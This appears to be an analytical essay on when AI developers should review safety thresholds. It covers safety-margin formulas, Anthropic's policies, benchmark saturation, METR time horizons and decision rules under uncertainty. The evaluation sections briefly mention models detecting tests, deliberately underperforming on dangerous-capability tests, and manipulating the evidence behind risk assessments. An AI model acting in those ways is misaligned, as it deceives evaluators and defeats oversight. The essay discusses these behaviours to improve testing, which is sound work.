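The limit of 50 closures protects the barrier itself, because frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. All three thresholds are deadlines for finishing the work, so officials must make the decisions 10, 20 or more years earlier.

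The Environment Agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. It can also review the plan early if an indicator changes significantly. Its monitoring review *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), published before the first full update in 2023, found that the sea at Southend had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911 but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990.

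*Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* (Brand and Haigh) describes software that simulates many possible futures to predict how often the barrier will close. Its results, which combined newer climate data with the natural cycles of the tides, led the agency to bring the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050. The planned height of the walls stayed the same, and because officials had already agreed what to build, they only had to change the date.

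Two other changes came mostly from longer estimates of planning time, rather than from the water. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* shows that the agency now wants to choose the future barrier by 2040 instead of 2050, to leave more time for planning and approval, although the barrier is still due in 2070. The agency also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The walls are still due in 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 rather than in 2035. A plan can thus fall behind because people underestimated how long their own work would take, even if they measured the danger correctly.

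The reviews have slipped a little. The agency had expected to publish the 2023 update in 2022. It had scheduled its next monitoring review for 2025 but posted the summary in August 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) web page. A year's delay does little damage to a plan with lead times of 20 or 30 years, but it would be serious for a plan that deals with AI.

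### How large the safety margin should be

A safety margin is the gap between the indicator level at which an organisation raises an alert and the level it considers dangerous. The faster the indicator moves and the longer people take to respond, the larger the margin must be.

Suppose testers score AI models' hacking ability every *T* months on a 100-point scale, and experts regard 80 as dangerous. In the worst case, the models' true ability passes a lower alert level just after a test, so nobody finds out for *T* months. Analysts then take *L* months to interpret the result, and engineers take *P* months to prepare the safeguards. If ability rises by *g* points a month, it climbs *g*(*T* + *L* + *P*) points above the alert level before the safeguards are ready.

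Tests also make errors, and a low reading can hide a model that has already passed the alert level. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is *s* points, the organisation adds an allowance of *zs*, where *z* depends on how often it is willing to be caught out. With errors that follow a bell curve, a *z* of 1.64 means that about one test in 20 will understate ability by more than the allowance. The alert must therefore sit at least this far below the danger level:

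*g*(*T* + *L* + *P*) + *zs*

In a hypothetical case, ability rises 1.5 points a month, tests take place every three months, analysis takes one month, safeguards take four, and the typical error is 2 points. The three periods add up to eight months, so the margin is 1.5 × 8 + 1.64 × 2, or 15.3 points, and the alert should be set at about 65. If ability rises twice as fast, the margin grows to 27.3 points and the alert has to drop to about 53. The table shows how various improvements would change the margin.

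| Arrangement | Margin at 1.5 points a month | Margin at 3 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 15.3 | 27.3 |
| Test every month | 12.3 | 21.3 |
| Halve the measurement error | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| Prepare safeguards early, so that they take one month | 10.8 | 18.3 |
| Test every month and prepare safeguards early | 7.8 | 12.3 |

Preparing the safeguards early helps most because it saves the most time. If the organisation also runs monthly tests, it can cope with doubled growth on a smaller safety margin than it first needed.

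The table doesn't account for the errors that more frequent testing can introduce. If monthly tests are so rushed that the typical error doubles to 4 points, the margin at the slower rate of progress becomes 15.6 points, slightly larger than with careful tests every three months. At the faster rate it becomes 24.6 points, still smaller than the 27.3 points for careful tests every three months. Rushed monthly testing can therefore be worthwhile when progress is fast, but not when it is slow.

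The formula assumes that scores rise steadily, but they jump when a new AI model is released. An average rise of 1.5 points a month might mean a new model every six months that scores 9 points higher. Two such jumps can fall within the eight months the organisation needs to respond, so the margin has to be 21.3 points. Testing each new model before anyone uses it is much less burdensome than widening the margin.

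The choice of *g* matters most, and using last year's average is risky because progress can speed up. OpenAI's pretraining loss, for instance, began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. If the hacking score sped up by the same factor, the margin would be about 87 points, more than the distance from zero to the danger level. No alert could then come early enough, so the developer would need to have the safeguards ready beforehand or slow its own development.

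Unlike flood planners, who cannot stop the sea from rising, AI developers can pause development. If a company promises to stop building more capable models as soon as analysts confirm a result, its safety margin no longer has to allow for capability growth while it prepares safeguards. In the original case, that cuts the margin to 9.3 points. A company that might break this promise should keep the full margin.

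### Anthropic's early buffer

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, set both a safety margin and a testing interval. The margin was a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which counts efficiency improvements as extra computing power. Anthropic was supposed to run tests every three months to show that a model was at least that far from a dangerous capability.

After a year, Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest tests three days late and acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict how far away a capability was with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The delay was trivial, because effective compute grows by less than 2% in three days if it grows ninefold a year, the rate in Anthropic's own example of normal progress. Not knowing the size of the buffer was a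 much bigger problem, because testing on time is of limited use if nobody knows how close a model is to the capability.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. According to Anthropic, the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to keep running tests when they should have been improving them. The constructed case shows that this can be a good reason, but a sixfold buffer might not have provided the extra time that the change used.

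Effective compute grows exponentially, so a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months at ninefold annual growth (12 × ln 6 ÷ ln 9). In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, where annual growth is 81-fold, it would last about five months. The table shows how much time remains for analysis and safeguards if a model enters the buffer just after a test.

| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
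|---|---|---|
| Life of a sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left with tests every three months | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Time left with tests every six months | 3.8 months | None |

The 2024 version partly addressed this by also requiring a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. At 81-fold growth a year, that would happen after 3.8 months, ahead of the six-month date. This trigger is especially useful because it brings assessments forward when progress speeds up. But if Anthropic had kept the sixfold buffer, only about a month of it would have remained when the assessment came due.

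Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much further development would improve a model's results, because it judged the science of testing too immature for a precise figure. The science was immature, but a large measurement error is a reason for a wider margin. A company can publish a rough figure, explain that it is rough and correct it at the next review. Without any figure, neither its staff nor outsiders can tell whether the testing interval is too long.

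### Review duties at the end of 2026

Frontier developers now have review duties from their own policies and from governments. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act until harmonised standards are available. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding, and its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the main review duties in these documents with those in Anthropic's current policy.

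| Document | Regular reviews | Events that require an extra review or report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A Risk Report every three to six months; an outside check on whether it followed its procedures about once a year | It releases a significantly more capable model, or determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks |
| EU Code of Practice | The safety framework at least once a year; the report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions | The company has reason to think that the framework or report no longer holds |
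| SB 53 | The safety framework at least once a year; a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model |

All three combine fixed review dates with events that trigger a review. The EU code also requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin for gains in capability after an assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get round. The first two correspond fairly closely to growth and measurement error in the formula, and the third is a useful addition. Companies that sign choose the size of the margin themselves.

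Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff can use. In some cases, outside reviewers must also examine the reports. Each report describes the situation up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be seven months old when the next one appears. In seven months, effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold at the normal rate in Anthropic's example, and about 13-fold at the doubled rate. Anthropic should plan for the faster rate because it has now met its threshold for automated AI research.

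The rule for extra reports is meant to cover such gaps. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That deadline is short, but the 30 days begin only when the company decides that the model poses such risks, and the dispute over when it met the research threshold showed how late such a decision can come. Anthropic could avoid much of this delay by counting the 30 days from when its staff first use a new model for large-scale research, a date it would have in its own records.

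SB 53 includes a small measure of planned adaptation, requiring California's technology department to advise the legislature every year from 2027 on whether to update the law's definitions, including its compute threshold for frontier models. Efficiency gains could make that threshold badly out of date between annual recommendations, and legislators will still have to vote on any change. They could shorten the delay by letting the department adjust the threshold within limits set in the law.

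## Keeping AI tests informative as models improve

A safety margin works only if test scores keep rising as models gain ability. On many AI tests, scores stop rising this way while people still rely on them. This has five common causes, each of which leaves its own signs in the data.

| Problem | Effect on scores | Signs in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: the test has become too easy for the best models | Hides differences between them | The top scores bunch together near the maximum |
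| Leaked items: test tasks or answers got into the training data | Too high | Models do much better on old public tasks than on new ones of the same kind |
| Weak elicitation: testers failed to draw out a model's full ability | Too low | The same model improves sharply with better tools, clearer instructions or more time |
| Scoring errors: the answer key is wrong or a task is broken | Usually too low for the best models | Strong models all fail the same tasks, which weaker ones may pass |
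| Test recognition: a model behaves differently because it detects a test | Too high or too low | Results change when testers make the scenario more realistic |

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when its scores are close to the ceiling and cannot reliably separate the best models. If the best models have similar but low scores, the paper calls this stagnation, because a better model may still score clearly higher.

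New benchmarks also become saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, reports a saturation rate of 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, so a benchmark's age is a poor guide to whether it is still informative.

Developers often leave saturated benchmarks out of their reports, which makes models harder to compare. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, the two benchmarks where Indian models get their strongest results. Developers may also omit scores for commercial reasons, so a missing score doesn't prove that the model is weak or that the benchmark is saturated.

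Errors in a test's answer key can look like room for improvement. If 6 answers in a 100-question key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94. A score of 97 would be suspicious, because the model could get the extra points only by luck or by having learned the wrong answers from a leaked key.

Weak elicitation is the most worrying problem in a safety test because it makes a dangerous model look harmless. According to Rosa Del Mar (2026), METR builds software around a model to get the best results it can on one set of tasks, then tests the model with that software on separate tasks. It uses separate tasks because instructions tuned on the final test might work only there.

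It matters little if a model recognises a mathematics test, as long as it performs as well as it can. Recognition matters more in tests of behaviour, where a model might act well only because it has detected the test, and in tests of dangerous abilities, where it might deliberately underperform. Testers can run matched scenarios, one plainly artificial and one copied from real use, and compare the results. A difference suggests that detecting the test changed the model's behaviour. Finding no difference is only weak evidence against this, since the model may have recognised both scenarios as tests.

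### The item response formula

Designers of school and university exams use a formula that shows why saturated tests reveal so little:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

*P* is the chance that a model solves a task. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The number *a* sets how sharply *P* changes around that point. Analysts estimate all these quantities together from a record of which models solved which tasks.

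Suppose *a* is 1 and every task in a test has the same difficulty. If an old model's ability is 4 units above that difficulty and a new model's is 5 units above, the success rate rises from 98.2% to 99.3%. On 100 tasks, the new model solves about one more, a difference that chance often produces. If the tasks' difficulty is instead midway between the two models' abilities, the success rate rises from 38% to 62%, and the new model solves about 24 more tasks out of 100. For the expected gain to match the usual 95% margin of error, testers would need about 730 of the easy tasks but about 30 of the harder ones.

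Tasks that are far too hard also make progress difficult to detect. When a model's ability rises from 5 units below a task's difficulty to 4 units below, its chance of success rises only from 0.7% to 1.8%. If a saturated test is replaced with the hardest one possible, scores may therefore stay near zero for a long time, with no warning that models are getting closer to solving the tasks. To remain informative as models improve, a test needs tasks across a wide range of difficulty.

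The formula also helps testers find bad tasks. A model has a 1.8% chance of solving a task 4 units above its ability, so if it solves five out of ten such tasks, testers should check for a leak. If more able models do worse on a task, the answer key is probably wrong.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

When testers replace a test, they need to know how the new scores relate to the old ones. They can find out by including some of the same tasks in both versions or by running some of the same models on both.

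For example, two versions of a test might share ten tasks. Analysts fit the formula to each version separately, so each scale has its own arbitrary zero. If the shared tasks have an average difficulty of 3 on the old scale and −1 on the new one, adding 4 to every new figure puts both versions on the old scale. If the units differ in size, the analysts also multiply the new figures by a constant. If the versions share models rather than tasks, analysts match the models' abilities instead of the tasks' difficulties.

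This adjustment goes wrong if the shared tasks have leaked. Newer models then score too high on them, and the tasks' average difficulty on the new scale might come out at −1.5. The analysts would add 4.5, which would overstate the ability of every model on the new test by half a unit.

Models that take both the old and new versions of a test can link the two sets of scores, but they make a poor link if they score near the top or bottom of either version. On 100 equally difficult tasks, going from 50 correct answers to 51 raises the estimate of a model's ability by 0.04 units, but going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.7. The best linking models score in the middle range on both versions. Testers should run them before the old test saturates and developers withdraw the older models.

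Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same idea to many benchmarks at once. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, because overlaps in testing connect the benchmarks. Epoch AI anchors the scale at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

The intervals around the scores show how well the index can distinguish between models. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 lie within half a point of one another, but their intervals are 3 to 6 points wide, so their order means little. Gemini 3 Pro, then the leader, scored 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends further above the score than below it, as one would expect when few tasks are hard enough to test a model. At the low end, the small model Phi-1.5 scored 85, with an interval of 33 to 100.

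Rating models on a single scale also assumes that they improve at everything more or less together. Epoch AI regards the 2024 speed-up in its index as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's measure in October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it looks, because developers were then training models heavily on mathematics and coding problems that a computer could check, and such problems are common in benchmarks. Both measures could have risen faster than models' ability at other kinds of work.

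### How METR measures time horizons

METR's measure has more intuitive units. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on software and research tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the item response formula with human time as the measure of difficulty.

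Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times out of five. It can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45%, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours.

According to METR (2026), a five-hour horizon means that a model can replace five hours of continuous human labour with a 50% success rate, not that it can work alone for that long. The model usually takes far less time than the human would.

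METR's horizon estimates became less precise as models reached the longest tasks. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed how long a human would take instead of measuring it.

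A small number of tasks also makes a test easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's measured time horizon considerably. A developer could achieve this without seeing the tasks, by training on many similar problems in cybersecurity and machine learning.

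METR revised the tasks in January 2026. It removed flawed ones and, by Metavert's count, increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) judged that the improvement justified a slight change in what it was estimating. The estimated trend also changed, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Anyone who compares horizons from the old and new tasks risks mistaking a change in the test for progress.

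The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

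*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how the trend would change if METR's figures for how long tasks take people are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but multiplying every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

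A company could therefore more safely use time horizons to track the pace of progress than to decide whether a model has passed a fixed level. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 would make an alert a little over four months early or late.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) made METR's next revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluating public models on abilities that could help speed up AI research. They added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

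Progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed since then, but progress was clearly near the fast end of what Cotra expected.

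The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

These two results matter because AI research involves judging what to study as well as writing code. Developers have quickly improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. A long time horizon on checkable tasks could therefore exaggerate how close models are to automating research. But models' judgement could also improve suddenly, and a test on which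 every model scores zero would give no warning of that.

Measurement is getting harder partly because human comparisons become more expensive as tasks get longer. If METR wanted three experts to attempt each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, the 3,600 hours would cost $540,000 at $150 an hour. Two doublings later, after about seven months, the equivalent tasks would take 160 hours each and cost about $2.2 million in total. Estimating the human times would be much cheaper, but would add to the uncertainty that ErnestScribbler measured. METR also has limited staff time, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some models entirely.

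### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling question sets | Leaks, and saturation if the new questions are harder | Experts must keep writing questions, and analysts must link each version |
| Private test data | Leaks | Outsiders cannot inspect the questions for errors |
| Open-ended tasks | Saturation and narrow training | Skilled people must judge each answer, so samples are small |
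| Trials with people | Finding out whether an ability makes a practical difference | Trials are slow and need many participants |
| Evidence from real use | Artificial tasks and test recognition | The evidence comes late, and companies control most of it |

With a rolling question set, testers replace part of the test on a schedule. For example, a 400-question test might replace 100 questions every three months, so that each question lasts a year and 300 always carry over to link one version to the next. At $500 a question, this would cost $200,000 a year. The questions that carry over have had the most time to leak, so testers should keep at least some of them secret. Paying experts to write the questions is probably worthwhile. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better, although differences in the benchmarks' ages complicate that comparison.

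**Private test data.** In July 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for testing AI models on unpublished data. Organisations supply the datasets, and developers volunteer their models. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three image-analysis tasks: controlling tiny semiconductor devices called quantum dots (641 trials), checking human genetic variants (10,000) and recognising public safety emergencies (3,000). NIST posts every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model, and updates its summary reports at least once a year. It plans to add harder tasks as models improve.

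That last promise is important because keeping tests secret prevents leaks but does not stop models from improving. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets did little to prevent saturation, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. NIST's first tasks are also only distantly related to the dangers described in safety frameworks. Developers worried about a bad result can decline to take part, so a voluntary platform is better for comparing the models that are submitted than for finding the most dangerous one.

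Open-ended tasks, such as METR's evaluation-design task, have no answer key to leak, but small samples limit what they can establish. If judges found none of 20 designs useful, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Judges can also disagree, so testers should have several people score the same answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

In "uplift studies", researchers ask some participants to work with AI and others to work without it, then compare the results. NIST has drafted guidance on these studies. They have become harder to run as AI has become more useful. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes software developers holding back work because they expected AI to speed it up. Many developers now also run several AI agents at once, which makes it difficult to say how long any one task took.

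Developers can greatly distort a trial's result by keeping some of their tasks out of it. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the other half, so the average saving is 35%. If the developer keeps four-fifths of the first group out of the trial, the average saving measured falls to about 18%. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing tasks from the developer's full list, provided the developer agrees to do some of them without AI. METR is also exploring software that analyses records of developers' work with AI agents.

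Evidence from real use can differ greatly from benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of its index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from Epoch's index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

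Naam concludes that the benchmark charts dramatically overestimate what AI can do in real research. That is a fair criticism of people who read a time horizon as a forecast of office work, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of safety tests. Real assignments are often vague and depend on knowledge that only colleagues have, while an attacker can choose a well-defined target and try repeatedly. Safety testers therefore need to know what a model can do under favourable conditions, rather than the everyday performance that matters to employers.

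### When to retire a test

Whether an automatic cut-off marks a test as saturated can depend on the choice of formula. Akhtar and colleagues score saturation from 0 to 1 by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected error. By default, they calculate that error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%, the default method gives 0.86 (high saturation), but using all 400 questions gives 0.05 (low). When they checked the effect of this change, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar. The index is useful for deciding which tests to examine first, but a high score alone is not enough reason to retire a test.

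A better rule has separate conditions for replacing a test and for withdrawing it:

1. **Order the replacement early.** Suppose all tasks are equally difficult, ability rises one unit every four months and a new test takes nine months to build. To have it ready when the best model reaches 95%, testers must start when that model scores about 67%.
2. **Look for other causes.** If the top scores bunch together, check the answer key, look for leaks and try harder to draw out the models' abilities. Remove leaked or broken tasks at once and recalculate the old scores.
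3. **Link the two versions.** Run both on several models that score between about 20% and 80% on each.
4. **Withdraw the old test from comparisons of leading models.** Do this when the gap between the best and fifth-best models has stayed within the 95% margin of error for two rounds and their scores are near the ceiling. Bunching at a low score is not enough.
5. **Keep it for screening weaker models.** Like Karnofsky's cheaper tests, it can still clear a model that fails it after a serious attempt to draw out the model's ability.

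If a test of a dangerous ability saturates before its replacement is ready, testers can't tell whether a new model is slightly or much more capable than the last. The developer should then treat the test as incomplete. Under a commitment like the repaired hacking promise, which applies if the outside firm cannot complete its test, the developer would then have to put the safeguards in place.

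## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Even a good test can leave people unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. What happens then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company has to add safeguards only when somebody proves that the model is dangerous, the model goes ahead without them. Criminal courts work this way, since the prosecutor has to prove guilt. If the company first has to rule the danger out, the model has to wait, just as a new drug can't be sold until its manufacturer shows regulators that it is safe enough.

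Anthropic has used both approaches. In October 2024, it began requiring an "affirmative case" that each model was far enough from its thresholds, partly because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks. Under the current policy, a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research when Anthropic determines that it has, so a doubtful case counts as not crossed. The policy requires less proof that automation is the cause, since a plausible link is enough.

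### A rule for doubtful cases

A simple calculation shows how much doubt a company should accept. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and *M* the cost of missing a real danger. If the company adds the safeguards, it wastes *C* when the model is safe, an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. If it leaves them out, it loses *M* when the model is dangerous, an expected loss of *pM*. Adding them is the better choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

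*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

Strictly, *M* is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus what they would have cost.

If needless safeguards and a missed danger are equally bad, the company should act when danger is more likely than not. Someone who wants 95% certainty of danger before acting treats needless safeguards as 19 times worse than a missed danger. If a missed danger were instead 50 times worse, the company should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

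Suppose 10% of models like this one are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170). An unflagged model still has a 2.4% chance (20 out of 830), which is above 2%, so the company should add the safeguards anyway.

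A second company might require evidence that danger is more likely than not. It would leave the safeguards out even when the test flagged the model, because the probability of danger would still be only 47%. The two companies have the same test and the same evidence, but the first always adds safeguards and the second never does, because each has set a burden of proof that makes the test result irrelevant to its decision.

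A better test would change this for the first company. If the test detected 84% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a clean result would lower the probability to just below 2%. With the original test, a second clean result from an equally good, independent test would lower it to about 0.5%. But two tests often share a weakness. If a model deliberately underperforms on both, the second result adds almost no evidence.

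All these numbers are guesses, because nobody has a record of how often AI models turn out to be catastrophically dangerous. Putting a guess into a formula can make it seem more reliable than it is. One way to address this is to try several guesses and see whether the decision changes. The table shows the results for the same constructed test.

| Chance of danger before the test | *M* is 5 times *C* | *M* is 50 times *C* | *M* is 500 times *C* |
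|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never add safeguards | Add them if flagged | Always add them |
| 5% | Add them if flagged | Add them if flagged | Always add them |
| 10% | Add them if flagged | Always add them | Always add them |
| 30% | Add them if flagged | Always add them | Always add them |

Suppose two directors put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 10% and 30% before a test, and the test comes back clean. If they agree that a missed danger is 50 times worse than needless safeguards, they don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates still favour safeguards. If they start from 5% and 10%, the disagreement affects the decision, and more research could be worth paying for. A company that refuses to write down numbers still makes these guesses implicitly. If it starts from 10% and releases a model without safeguards after a clean result, it is acting as if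 a missed danger were less than about 40 times worse than needless safeguards. It would be better to publish that figure and let other people criticise it.

The objection still partly holds when *M* is enormous. The right-hand column then always gives the same answer, so the test result makes no difference to the decision. The company should then either make the safeguards permanent or find a much better test.

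The company bears most of *C*, while the public would suffer most of *M*. A company that considers only its own losses might therefore choose the left-hand column when the public would choose the right-hand one. This is a good reason to involve someone from outside the company, even if its staff are competent and sincere.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below an older threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

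If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. This fits the decision rule well, because a report takes little effort compared with most safeguards and so is worth writing even if the chance of danger is small.

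In its wider Risk Report that month, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence came from a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and so as evidence of safety. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

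METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May, it had further test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. That was reasonable evidence by then, but Anthropic could not have had it in February. A company that has to decide before release cannot use months of uneventful deployment as evidence.

Outsiders could not have checked the February argument themselves. It relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

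By August, the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, as the newer threshold requires. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's next Risk Report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

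The estimate was so close to 2 that Anthropic could neither show nor rule out that it had crossed the threshold. "Not yet" was a fair summary if the standard was proof of a doubling, but it obscured how close the estimate was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

METR published its own assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted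 access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. This is slightly awkward at this threshold because Anthropic warns in its own policy that AI systems this advanced might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. METR could easily guard against this by repeating the main calculations with another company's model.

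The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal capability index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
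| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent pace look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because 1.4 is well short of a doubling. The index also consists mostly of well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer work may have been slower.

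Including internal data changed the answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The threshold requires only a plausible link to automation, so even a much lower share might have met it.

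Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, checks whether a doubling of overall progress is consistent with what researchers report. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

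The agreement is interesting but not strong evidence. Cotra's model is deliberately simple, and METR had warned in May that surveys of this kind rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

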